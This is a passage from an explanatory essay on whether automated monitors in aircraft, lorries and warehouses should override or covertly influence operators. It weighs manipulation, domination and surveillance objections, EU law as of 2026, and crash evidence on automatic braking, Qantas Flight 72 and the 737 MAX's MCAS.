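Better information would not have helped on the Germanwings flight, which the co-pilot crashed deliberately. One reply is that such cases are extremely rare, whereas a monitor that nobody can cancel would run on every flight. Suppose a pilot deliberately crashes one airliner in every 100 million flights. Even a monitor that stopped every such attempt would save lives overall only if it caused fewer than one crash in 100 million flights, assuming each crash killed the same number of people. The software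 on the Boeing 737 MAX, which pilots could switch off, caused crashes far more often than that.

This argument depends on the monitor being unreliable, however, so a good enough monitor would overcome it. Those who want the operator to have the last word can also give it to more than one person. After the crash, European regulators recommended keeping two people in the cockpit at all times, and a monitor could likewise require two crew members to cancel a pull-up near the ground. That would have stopped a lone co-pilot, though it could waste vital seconds when the monitor is wrong and one pilot is incapacitated.

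Under both remedies, the person at the controls does not always have the final say. Chiodo and colleagues cite an analysis by Sterz and others that gives four conditions for effective oversight: the person must understand the system, have the self-control to act on their own judgement, have the power to intervene, and intend to serve the purpose of the oversight. The co-pilot had the power to intervene but did not intend to serve that purpose. A machine has reason to defer to a person only to the extent that the person's commands indicate what it should do, and the co-pilot's commands did not indicate this.

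Air traffic controllers had time to notice the descent and call the aircraft repeatedly, but they had no way to change its course. A remote link would have given them the last word, but it would also have given hackers a way to take over an aircraft with an honest pilot. The cockpit door was a similar case, because airlines had reinforced it after September 2001 to stop hijackers and it kept the captain out.

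## The case against watching and steering people

A lorry driver who can cancel every intervention and ignore every warning still works in front of a camera, and somebody else still decides what the software does with the pictures. People who oppose watching and steering operators think this can wrong the driver even if the monitor prevents accidents, so they can accept the F-16's safety record in full. In their view, a monitor can wrong an operator in the same way that a doctor wrongs a patient by lying to get them to take a medicine that works.

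Critics object to manipulation, personalised steering (known as hypernudging), domination and surveillance. They often treat these as one objection, but the four need separating because a remedy for one can make another worse.

### Manipulation

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence. To manipulate people is to influence their decisions intentionally and covertly, by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. The influence is hidden if they are unaware of it and could not easily discover it by trying. Applied to an operator, the argument runs:

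1. Operators are autonomous when they decide for reasons that they recognise and endorse as their own.
2. Operators cannot recognise or endorse an influence that someone has hidden from them.
3. So a monitor that manipulates operators reduces their autonomy, even when it steers them towards something they want.

Manipulation harms the way a person decides, so a good outcome does not cancel the harm. Susser and colleagues allow that it might be justified if somebody's life were in immediate danger and nothing else would save them, though they expect such cases to be rare. A monitor in a lorry often deals with danger to life, but it can usually sound an alarm or apply the brakes, so its makers can seldom claim that nothing else would work.

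On this definition an alarm is not manipulative, because the driver hears it and knows what it is for. The objection applies to subtler messages, such as suggestions that a monitor might save for late in a shift because it has learned that the driver is lonely then and gives in most easily. Susser and colleagues mention that Uber reminded drivers who tried to log off how close they were to an earnings goal, though they add that many drivers probably understand what such prompts are doing. If its influence is hidden, a prompt like this harms a tired driver's autonomy whether it keeps him on the road or persuades him to stop and sleep.

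Some philosophers instead define manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. The safety score may count as manipulation under this definition, since the driver can see the score and obeys it because he would lose something by refusing.

*Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply in the same journal, argues that manipulation can leave a person fully autonomous, so anyone who claims that a technology reduces autonomy has to test that claim. A driver who learns how a well-timed message got him to a rest stop may be entirely happy about it. Critics can still object that manipulation is disrespectful. The legal scholar Yeung (2016) writes in *‘Hypernudge’* that exploiting people's irrationality expresses contempt for their ability to reason about their own affairs. No measurement of the driver's autonomy could refute that objection, but it doesn't establish how much the disrespect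 should count against a crash.

### Hypernudging

Yeung uses "hypernudge" for a nudge that software personalises and keeps updating with data about the person. She contrasts a speed hump with Google Maps. Drivers can ignore either, but the hump stays the same, while Google Maps works out new directions as soon as a driver leaves the suggested route. The driver's data change what that driver sees next. They also go back to the company for other uses, and are combined with everyone else's data to reveal patterns that change what all drivers see.

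Her case against this can be put as three premises. The freedom to refuse a nudge protects people less when they cannot easily notice or resist the nudge. An adaptive system is harder to notice and resist than a fixed one, particularly when its workings are a trade secret. The company behind it has far more knowledge and power than the person, and usually has commercial aims. So a driver who is formally free to refuse has much less protection than a driver at the speed hump.

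The earlier formula for choosing a message produces hypernudges once the software learns, and keeps updating, a separate model of how each driver responds. If guilt influences a driver more reliably than facts do, the formula selects a message that makes him feel guilty, because that message makes the action the firm wants more likely. The formula has no term that distinguishes giving a reason from exploiting a weakness. The firm meant to influence the driver but may never have known that the messages worked through guilt, so it is unclear whether this is intentional manipulation in Susser and colleagues' sense.

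Personalisation also has benefits. Yeung notes that speed humps slow down ambulances too, and that adaptive systems can avoid this problem. A drowsiness monitor that learns how a particular driver's eyes look at rest will give him fewer false alarms. The objection is therefore more convincing against personalised persuasion than against personalised sensing. Designers cannot separate the two completely, since choosing between a soft tone and a loud alarm requires estimating how the driver will respond. But they can keep the software from learning which worries or flattery influence him.

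### Domination

The philosopher Philip Pettit, in *Republicanism* (1997), describes domination as subjection to someone who can interfere in your choices at will. The standard example is a slave with a kindly master. The master may never give a harsh order, but he could at any moment, so the slave is unfree and has good reason to keep the master happy.

Applied to a monitor, the argument assumes that being subject to unchecked power is a wrong even when its holder uses it kindly. It also assumes that the employer can change the thresholds, scoring and penalties at will, and that the driver has no effective way to contest the changes. If so, the employer dominates the driver even if the software always treats him fairly. Being able to cancel a tug on the wheel doesn't give him any say in the settings.

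Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, describe how such power affects people who get work through an app. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and the companies later cleared nearly half of them of wrongdoing. Drivers in research across a dozen countries said they accepted rides they thought unsafe, without being ordered to, because refusing could lower their ratings and endanger their accounts.

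Employers had power over workers long before AI, so critics who raise this objection have to explain what the monitor adds. The most plausible answer is that it extends the employer's reach. Software can watch every driver all night, which no foreman can do, and the firm can change the rules for a whole fleet in an afternoon. The objection would be much weaker if drivers helped set the rules and had an effective way to appeal decisions, even if the camera kept running.

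### Surveillance

The objection to surveillance is that being watched harms people even before the monitor sends any signal, and even if nobody misuses the pictures. The objection rests on three assumptions: people change their conduct when they know someone may be watching, including conduct that is none of the watcher's business; a sensor fitted for one purpose picks up much else; and people are entitled to keep some of their inner life to themselves, even at work. For example, a camera that measures a driver's eyelids also films him taking a tablet or crying after a phone call.

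Yeung contrasts hypernudging with Jeremy Bentham's Panopticon, a prison design in which inmates can never tell whether a guard is looking. That uncertainty is what controls them, so they have to know they might be watched. Hypernudging works through continuous, subtle feedback and may work better if people don't notice it. Telling a driver about the camera therefore weakens the objection that the system is manipulative, but it can strengthen objections to surveillance.

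The surveillance objection is weakest against sensors that store no data. A camera that measures eyelid closure inside the cab, sounds an alarm and deletes the image reveals much less about the driver than one that sends video to head office, though the driver still has to trust the firm's description of what the camera does.

### Override or influence

Steering the lorry back briefly stops the driver from going where he meant to go, but he feels the wheel move, so he knows what happened and can complain. Influence leaves his options open, but if it is hidden, he doesn't know there is anything to complain about. Susser and colleagues draw the same contrast between coercion and manipulation. People usually know when someone is coercing them, whereas those who discover that someone has manipulated them feel "played".

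The argument that influence is worse than overrides for personal autonomy holds only if overrides are always visible. A safety filter can add so little braking that the driver thinks the car just has good brakes. Boeing's manual for 737 MAX pilots left out the software that pushed the plane's nose down. A hidden override is the worst case because the operator loses an option without knowing it. An open warning removes no options and hides nothing. It is harder to say whether an open override or hidden influence is worse.

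A rare, open override of a driver's mistake is easier to reconcile with his autonomy than months of hidden influence, partly because hidden influence can change far more of his decisions. Emergency braking that acts twice a year takes two decisions away from him. A system that makes 40 suggestions a shift makes 8,800 over 220 shifts, and if one in a hundred changes his decision without his noticing, that is 88 decisions. Many will be trivial, such as which filling station to use, but hidden influence can also affect choices that braking doesn't, such as whether to work another night or join a strike.

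### A pilot, a lorry driver and a warehouse worker

The comparison comes out differently for different operators. The entries below describe typical cases, and individual workers vary a good deal.

| | Airline pilot | Lorry driver | Warehouse worker with a scanner that sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Trains on the system, often under a union agreement | Accepts the camera as a condition of the job | Accepts the scanner as a condition of the job |
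| Power to leave | Scarce skills, but moving can cost seniority | Depends on the demand for drivers | Often little |
| Risk to others | Hundreds of passengers | Anyone nearby on the road | Slight, unless driving a forklift |

An automatic pull-up does little harm to the pilot's autonomy, because she knows about it, probably wants it and carries passengers who have no control over the aircraft. Watching her is harder to justify without limits on who sees the results. Aviation has such limits for cockpit voice recordings. US law lets accident investigators publish a transcript of the relevant conversation but not the recording.

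The lorry driver's consent is weaker, but the danger to other people is still large enough to justify emergency braking and a drowsiness alarm. That danger does not justify every use of the same camera. For example, a score that includes how often he stops for coffee concerns the firm's costs, and he may be unable to refuse it without losing his job.

For the warehouse worker, an override may be the lesser intrusion. If the conveyor belt stops when her hand gets too close, she loses a second of work and avoids an injury. A scanner might instead show her rank, count down the seconds to the next item and learn which prompts speed her up. It leaves all her options formally open, but it steers her all day and protects hardly anyone. The objections to influence are strongest against this kind of scanner. If she moves to driving a forklift, monitoring her attention becomes easier to defend, although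 her consent and her power to leave have not changed.

### What could justify the monitor

The most obvious reply is that people consent. This works for somebody in a stop-smoking trial who installs an app, knows it will send messages at vulnerable moments and can delete it at any time. Yeung gives several reasons why consent usually works less well. One study estimated that reading all the privacy policies a person encounters would take 244 hours a year. Many harms build up across hundreds of separate agreements, so nobody can judge them one agreement at a time, and companies often collect data for purposes they have not yet thought of. When Facebook altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users to study their emotions, it claimed they had consented by accepting its terms of service.

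Yeung also argues that people who agree to share their data have not agreed to be deceived, which needs separate consent. She discusses "second-order consent", in which people agree in advance to a kind of deception without knowing the details. For example, a driver could tell the monitor to use whatever wording keeps him awake. That would answer much of the manipulation objection if he were free to refuse. An employee who will lose the job by refusing is not free to refuse, and European data protection authorities are reluctant to accept employees' consent for that reason.

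Disclosure works best against hidden influence. If the cab displays "loud alarm: no steering for four seconds", the driver can judge the alarm and dispute it. Susser and colleagues think that notice alone is not enough, because people need to know who is influencing them, how and why. A notice short enough to read leaves out much of this. Yeung adds that disclosing a nudge may weaken it, which experiments could test. Disclosure by itself also does nothing about domination, because a driver who is told everything about a scoring rule but cannot change it is still in his employer's power.

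John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may exercise power over people against their will only to prevent harm to others. This is a strong reply where the lorry is heading for a queue of cars. It can be added to the earlier threshold by counting only the loss to other people, $L_o$, so that the monitor may override when

$$p > \frac{C}{C + L_o}.$$

With $C = 10$, the threshold is about 1.1 per cent for a lorry that could cause others a loss of 900, and 50 per cent for a warehouse worker's mistake that would cause others a loss of only 10. Where only the operator is in danger, $L_o$ is zero and the monitor may never override on this ground.

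Mill makes an exception for a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, others may seize him, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the danger is uncertain, they should only warn him, unless he is in no state to reflect, for instance because he is delirious or too absorbed in something. The F-16 pilot staring at a target closely fits that exception. Mill also permits reasoning and pleading with people for their own good, so he would not object to an alarm. His argument does not support a score that penalises harmless habits, or manipulating operators for their own good.

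Collective bargaining over settings is the best reply to domination, because it gives workers some of the power they lack individually. A union can negotiate the intervention threshold, how many shifts are averaged, who may see the video and how a driver appeals. But many workers have no union, and a majority may accept a camera that exposes a colleague's illness. Other road users have no part in the bargaining, so the union and the employer might agree on a threshold that suits them both but endangers everyone else. Software also changes faster than contracts. According to a report that Yeung cites, Facebook typically changed its news feed algorithm two or three times a week. With software like that, a union would do better to bargain over what it may measure and maximise than over each version.

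### The law in December 2026

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only where this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The article also bans harmful exploitation of people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Because of the harm condition, the Act would probably allow a monitor that manipulates a driver into taking a rest he needs, though Susser and colleagues would still count this as harming his autonomy.

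The same article bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. According to the law firm Freshfields, the European Commission's guidelines extend the ban to inferring intentions. The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, but that includes typing patterns and body movements as well as faces. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices* gives the example of a call centre, which may not use webcams and voice recognition to track its employees' anger but may track its customers' emotions.

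The guidelines treat fatigue as a physical state, so detecting it does not count as emotion recognition and needs no exception. CMS mentions professional pilots as an example, and Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses* mentions professional drivers. A camera that detects a driver's anger does need an exception, and Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025), written when the guidelines were still a draft, reports that the Commission wants the exception read narrowly. Detecting burnout or depression at work, for example, remains banned. An anger detector that only triggers an alarm in the cab might qualify, but one that also feeds the employer's safety score probably could not. According to The Independent, a Commission official told reporters that the guidelines are not legally binding, so the courts may disagree with them.

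The Platform Work Directive of 2024 goes further for people who find work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA)'s copy of the text, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), shows that Article 7 forbids platforms to use automated monitoring or decision-making systems to process data on workers' emotional or psychological state or their private conversations. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) adds that platforms may not track workers off duty or predict whether they will join a union. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Platform Work Directive including data protection for workers by Council* also lists a ban on processing data that could reveal a worker's health and a rule that platforms may use biometric data only for authentication. These rules could restrict the use of a drowsiness camera in a ride-hailing car, even though the AI Act permits the same camera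 in a lorry.

Other provisions deal with domination. Platforms must explain how their systems monitor and evaluate workers, and must inform and consult workers' representatives before introducing or substantially changing these systems. Consultation is weaker than bargaining because the platform can go ahead even if the representatives object. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* reports that only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss a worker, and that workers can contest significant decisions and have a person review them. The directive also presumes that people are employees if the platform directs and controls their work. Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) notes that automated monitoring is among the facts that can establish this control, so monitoring drivers closely can help show that the platform employs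 them.

These rules apply only where a digital platform organises the work, so a lorry driver or warehouse worker with an ordinary employment contract usually gets no protection from them.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and only four met the deadline, according to Stawiska's *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (2026). The four were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had implemented parts of the directive, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status. Just before the deadline, eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft, according to Simet and Bacciarelli.

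A directive does not normally bind private companies until a national law puts it into effect, so a courier in Berlin cannot yet use the new rules against the app that scores him. The Commission can take governments that are late in passing such a law to the EU's Court of Justice, which can fine them. Existing law gives some protection in the meantime. In August 2026, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems.

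## Whether stepping in prevents more harm than it causes

A person could accept every objection to monitoring drivers with cameras and scores and still want a lorry that brakes by itself, if it saves enough lives. To show that it does, supporters of machine authority have to compare vehicles that can step in with similar vehicles that can't, and count every crash, including those the interventions cause. A list of rescues is weaker evidence, because some of those drivers would have braked in time anyway.

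People who would let the operator make the final decision could support their view by showing that false interventions are frequent or harmful enough to cancel the benefit of stepping in, or that a warning would have achieved most of that benefit. A single disaster can't prove their case, because it shows how harmful a false intervention can be but not how often one happens.

### Rear-end crashes

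Automatic emergency braking offers the best test because millions of cars have it and millions of similar cars don't. It uses a camera or radar to detect an imminent collision and applies the brakes if the driver hasn't. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, compared police-reported crashes of cars with and without it. According to the updated figures in IIHS's *Front crash prevention slashes police-reported rear-end crashes* (2016), automatic braking reduced rear-end crashes by 50 per cent and those with injuries by 56 per cent. A warning alone reduced them by 27 and 20 per cent respectively. Cars with automatic braking usually warn the driver too, so the braking itself seems to account for a little under half of the reduction in crashes and well over half of the reduction in crashes with injuries.

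In lorries, however, automatic braking did no better than a warning. Eric Teoh of the IIHS found that the rate of rear-end crashes among American lorries was 44 per cent lower with a warning and 41 per cent lower with automatic braking. Professional drivers may respond better to warnings, and a loaded lorry takes longer to stop, so braking at the last moment achieves less.

The largest study is *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), which links equipment records for 98 million vehicles to police reports from 16 states. It comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers pool data with the American road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The non-profit MITRE did the analysis, though the carmakers helped direct it and have an interest in the result.

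PARTS did not know how far each car had driven, so it used a method called quasi-induced exposure. The method treats being hit from behind as a measure of time on the road, because the driver in front usually has little to do with it. Suppose cars with automatic braking ran into the car ahead $a$ times and were themselves hit from behind $b$ times, and the figures for cars without it are $c$ and $d$. The estimated reduction is

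$$E = 1 - \frac{a/b}{c/d}.$$

If the first group ran into others 500 times and the second 1,000 times, and each group was hit 1,000 times, $E$ is 50 per cent. PARTS also adjusted for the driver's age and sex, alcohol, weather and the speed limit, among other things. Its main estimates, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets, are:

| System | Type of crash | Reduction in all crashes | Reduction in fatal or serious crashes |
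|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic braking | Running into the car ahead | 49.1% (48.5 to 49.7) | 41.8% (36.2 to 46.9) |
| Automatic braking for pedestrians | Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | 8.5% (3.6 to 13.2), injury crashes only | 10.0% (1.5 to 17.8) |
| Lane warning alone | Leaving the road | Not significant | Not significant |
| Lane warning and lane keeping | Leaving the road | 5.3% (3.1 to 7.4) | Not significant |
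| Lane warning, keeping and centring | Leaving the road | 4.4% (1.3 to 7.4) | 12% (0.9 to 21.2) |

The reduction from automatic braking also grew, from 45.5 per cent in cars of model years 2015 to 2017 to 51.6 per cent in those of 2021 to 2023. The study records whether a car left the factory with a system, but not whether the driver had switched it off. This probably lowers the figures, especially for lane keeping, which drivers use less than the other systems.

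The choice of control crash has a flaw when it comes to false interventions. If a car brakes for nothing and the car behind hits it, the formula counts the crash as time on the road, so the harm makes the system look better. Suppose needless braking raises the number of times a car is hit from behind by a fraction $s$. The true reduction in crashes with the car ahead is then

$$R = 1 - (1+s)(1-E).$$

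With $s$ at 5 per cent, the true reduction is 46.6 per cent instead of 49.1. If cars without the system hit others about as often as others hit them, needless braking would have to raise the number of hits from behind by about a third to cancel the crashes prevented. PARTS reports that its choice of control is supported by comparisons using miles driven, which would be very likely to show an increase of a third. So the net benefit for rear-end crashes looks secure. The pedestrian estimate is less secure, because an increase of only 9 per cent in hits from behind would account for all of it.

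PARTS's newest study, *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), looks for conditions in which cars with a given system appear in crashes more often than expected. For automatic braking, these include older drivers, curves, and roads covered in ice, snow or mud. The study does not measure effectiveness, but it cites earlier estimates of a 52.3 per cent reduction for drivers under 25 and 35.3 per cent for those aged 75 and over. The result for ice is consistent with the software overestimating the tyres' grip. The result for older drivers is more surprising, since braking that doesn't depend on the driver should help people with slow reactions most.

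### Pedestrians in the dark

Cicchino (2022), in *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk*, studied vehicle models on which the pedestrian system was optional. She compared crash rates per insured vehicle year, which avoids the problem with the control crash, and repeated the comparison with quasi-induced exposure. But buyers who pay extra for safety may drive more carefully.

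Cars with pedestrian automatic emergency braking (AEB) had 27 per cent fewer pedestrian crashes and 30 per cent fewer with injuries, according to IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022). The system made no difference at night on roads without streetlights. More than a third of fatal pedestrian crashes happen in those conditions, according to IIHS's *Regulators should require pedestrian AEB that works in the dark* (2022), so the overall percentage overstates the share of deaths the system prevents.

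Other estimates vary widely. A petition from IIHS-HLDI (2022), the institute and its sister organisation for insurance data, cites a 35 per cent reduction in pedestrian-related insurance claims, and statistically non-significant reductions of 14 and 16 per cent in studies of General Motors and Toyota vehicles. Cicchino's 27 per cent is about double the top of PARTS's margin of error. The two studies cover different vehicles and years, which may explain part of the gap. PARTS found no significant effect of lighting on the pedestrian system, but it had too few crashes to rule one out.

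### What the law requires of the brakes

In May 2024 NHTSA issued a rule (FMVSS 127) that requires automatic braking on new cars and light trucks. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, the main requirements are that a car must avoid hitting the vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 mph (100 km/h), detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, and brake by itself at up to 90 mph for vehicles and 45 mph for pedestrians. NHTSA expected the rule to save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year.

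Large manufacturers have until September 2029 to meet NHTSA's automatic emergency braking requirement. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed extending the deadline to September 2031, as CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports. The agency cited tests in which model year 2025 cars struggled at high speeds and in low light. Safety advocates called the delay unnecessary. The 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA adopts a final rule, although some headlines described the extension as settled.

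The carmakers' trade group sued in early 2025 to block the rule, and the case is pending. Its head, John Bozzella, says that without substantial changes the standard will make cars unpredictable and erratic to drive, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. His members would have to pay for compliance, but the complaint has a basis in physics. A car at speed $w$ that can brake at a rate $a$ must start braking at least

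$$t = \frac{w}{2a}$$

seconds before it would hit a stationary obstacle. With $a = 8$ m/s², that is 0.7 seconds at 40 km/h and 1.7 seconds at 100 km/h. Steering round the obstacle takes about the same time at any speed, roughly 0.9 seconds if the car has to move two metres sideways at 5 m/s². At 40 km/h, the monitor can wait until it is too late for the driver to steer clear. At 100 km/h, it has to brake while a driver who means to change lanes still has most of a second to do so. Avoiding every crash at high speed therefore means some needless braking, unless the monitor can tell what the driver intends.

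European law sets a lower standard for automatic braking but is already in force. According to IIHS's *Study shows front crash prevention works for large trucks too*, the EU has required automatic braking on most new heavy lorries since November 2013. Under the EU's General Safety Regulation, it has been mandatory on all new cars since July 2024, and since July 2026 it must also respond to pedestrians and cyclists. The technical standard requires a car to avoid a stationary vehicle only at speeds up to about 40 km/h, at which the monitoring system can still wait before braking.

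### Braking for no reason

In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into Honda's automatic braking after 278 complaints that cars had braked with nothing in the way. The inquiry covered about 1.7 million cars, and six of the complaints alleged a collision with minor injuries. The agency widened it in 2024 to nearly three million cars, by which time it had reports of dozens of crashes. In February 2022 it also began investigating Teslas that braked suddenly at motorway speeds, mostly with cruise control on. There had been 354 complaints among about 416,000 cars and no reported crashes, and complaints more than doubled within months.

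False braking is more dangerous in a lorry, which may weigh 36 tonnes. NHTSA has been investigating certain Freightliner lorries since May 2023, after 18 complaints of braking without an obstacle. Land Line's *NHTSA* reports that some of the lorries stopped completely in a traffic lane, and that drivers blame shadows from bridges and guardrails on bends for false braking. Land Line's *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates* describes a driver whose lorry braked on a snowy Michigan highway, jackknifed and nearly hit the central barrier. Land Line is a trade magazine owned by a drivers' association that opposes an American braking mandate for lorries, which NHTSA proposed in 2023 and has not yet adopted.

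Some faults can be fixed quickly. In October 2021, Tesla recalled 11,704 cars after a software update caused false warnings and braking, and it corrected the fault with another update. The ease of updating had also let the fault reach thousands of cars at once.

None of these counts gives the rate of false braking. Many drivers never complain, some who do may have missed something that the car detected, and the counts don't include the number of hours driven. NHTSA's rule tests for false braking in only two situations, when a car drives over a steel plate and when it drives between two parked cars. SlashGear's *NHTSA Proposes A New Deadline For Mandatory Automatic Emergency Brakes* reports that the agency asks for evidence on the dangers of unexpected braking in its latest proposal.

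### One warranted intervention in eleven

Even a very accurate monitor will mostly step in needlessly if the hazard is rare. Suppose a driver meets a true hazard, one that ends in a crash unless the monitor acts, once in 100,000 hours. The monitor detects 99 per cent of such hazards and gives one false alarm per 10,000 hours. Over a million hours there are 10 true hazards, of which it catches 9.9 on average, and 100 false alarms. The share of interventions that are warranted is

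$$\frac{9.9}{9.9 + 100} \approx 9\%,$$

or about one in eleven.

The hazard rate is realistic for cars. American police recorded about 6.2 million crashes in 2024, and Americans drive roughly 3.3 trillion miles a year. At an average of 30 mph, that is one recorded crash every 18,000 hours of driving. Nearly three in ten are rear-end crashes, or about one every 60,000 hours.

A monitor that checks the road ten times a second makes 360 million checks in 10,000 hours. Even if only one of those checks raises a false alarm, ten in every eleven interventions are needless, because almost all the checks take place when nothing is wrong.

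Designers can add a second sensor of a different kind, such as radar alongside a camera, and brake only if both detect the hazard. If each independently detects 99 per cent of hazards, both detect 98 per cent, so the monitor misses twice as many hazards as it would with one sensor. Some objects, such as an overhead sign, can mislead both sensors, so their false alarms coincide more often than they would by chance. If 5 per cent of false alarms are shared, the monitor makes 5 false interventions per million hours instead of 100, and two in three of its interventions are warranted.

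A monitor that needs the camera and radar to agree misses many more pedestrians where one sensor is weak. If the camera detects only 60 per cent of pedestrians on an unlit road, the monitor will detect at most 60 per cent, however good the radar is.

A later trigger gives the driver time to brake and the shadow time to pass. Suppose it removes 90 per cent of false alarms but leaves the monitor too late for some emergencies, so that it prevents 90 per cent of the crashes instead of 99. Then nearly half its interventions are warranted, but it misses ten times as many hazards. The table compares these designs over a million hours, with a loss of 1,000 for each missed hazard and two possible losses from a false intervention:

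| Design | Warranted interventions | False interventions | Missed hazards | Total loss if a false one costs 10 | Total loss if a false one costs 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| One sensor | 9.9 | 100 | 0.1 | 1,100 | 20,100 |
| Two sensors that must agree | 9.8 | 5 | 0.2 | 250 | 1,200 |
| One sensor, later trigger | 9 | 10 | 1 | 1,100 | 3,000 |

When a false intervention is only a nuisance, the monitor with one sensor is well worth having, even though ten in eleven of its interventions are needless. If each false intervention does 200 units of harm, on a scale where the hazard itself does 1,000, using the same monitor results in twice as much harm as having none. Harm of that size could arise if, for example, drivers start switching the system off. The later trigger has a large benefit in this case but none when false interventions are only a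 nuisance, which helps to explain why the F-16's ground-collision system waits so long. If a false intervention does as much harm as the hazard itself, a possibility aircraft designers have to consider, the monitor with one sensor results in ten times as much harm as no monitor.

### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when it twice pitched nose-down without a command from the pilots. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau traced the cause to the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A wing stalls when this angle gets too large, and the A330's flight protections lower the nose to prevent that.

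The aircraft had three units measuring its angle of attack, and one of them began to send false spikes. The flight computers compared the three readings, and if one jumped away from the others, the computers ignored it and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. This worked for nearly every pattern of spikes, but a second spike could get through if it arrived as the 1.2 seconds ran out. This happened on Flight 72, and the protections responded as if the aircraft were about to stall.

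The sudden drop threw passengers who weren't wearing seat belts against the ceiling. It injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. Twelve people were seriously hurt. The captain pulled back on his stick at once, but the aircraft did not respond at first. It recovered within seconds, and the crew landed at an airfield in Western Australia.

Airbus changed the software after Flight 72, which showed that three sensors are not enough when the logic that compares them has a gap. The bureau knew of no other such event in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister model, the A340. Nobody has counted the stalls that the protections prevented over those hours, so Flight 72 doesn't show that they do more harm than good.

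### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made the aircraft handle differently with its nose high. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle of attack was too large, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors for the angle, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

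Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 and failed in the following steps:

1. The sensor on the left side, which someone had calibrated wrongly, gave a reading about 21 degrees too high.
2. When the crew retracted the wing flaps, MCAS became active and pushed the nose down for up to ten seconds.
3. The captain raised the nose again with a switch on the control wheel. This stopped MCAS but also reset it, so it could start again five seconds after he released the switch.
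4. The captain countered it more than 20 times while other false warnings went off, and then handed control to the first officer, who used the switch too briefly to undo each push.
5. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

The crew could have cut power to the stabiliser's motor with two switches, as another crew had done on the same aircraft the evening before. But the Lion Air pilots did not know that MCAS existed, and its intermittent pushes did not look like the motor failure they had trained for. Boeing's safety analysis had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. A congressional committee later found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator.

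After the crash, Boeing told airlines about MCAS and reminded them of the switches. On 10 March 2019, another faulty reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. The pilots did use the switches, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the hand wheel that moves the stabiliser. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people aboard.

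Regulators grounded the aircraft for 20 months in the United States and longer elsewhere. The redesigned MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle gets too large, and the pilot can always overcome it by pulling back on the control column. Pilots also use a simulator to train for a failure.

MCAS contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people, and there is no record of it preventing one. A few weeks after the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the aircraft keep flying. The redesigned MCAS uses two sensors and switches itself off when they disagree, because it cannot determine which one is wrong. This is acceptable because pilots can fly the aircraft without it. A monitor that protects against a pressing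 danger would need a third sensor to keep working.

### Why some systems succeed

Four conditions help to account for these outcomes:

| System | What it has to measure | What it does | Sensing | The operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic braking for cars | Distance and closing speed | Brakes for a few seconds | Camera, radar or both | Usually knows about it and can often cancel it |
| F-16 ground-collision avoidance | Height, course and terrain | Pulls up briefly | Several sources, with integrity checks | Trains on it and can override it |
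| A330 flight protections | Angle of attack | Lowers the nose briefly | Three units, with a gap in the comparison | Trains on them but could not stop the first drop |
| Original MCAS | Angle of attack | Lowers the nose repeatedly | One sensor | Did not know about it, or had seconds to work out how to stop it |

If the hazard is measurable, engineers can check how often the monitor is right. A short, reversible action does less harm if the monitor is wrong. Redundant sensing makes mistakes rarer, and an operator who knows the system and can stop it limits the damage from the rest. These conditions come from a handful of cases chosen with hindsight, and the A330 met most of them, yet more than a hundred people were injured.

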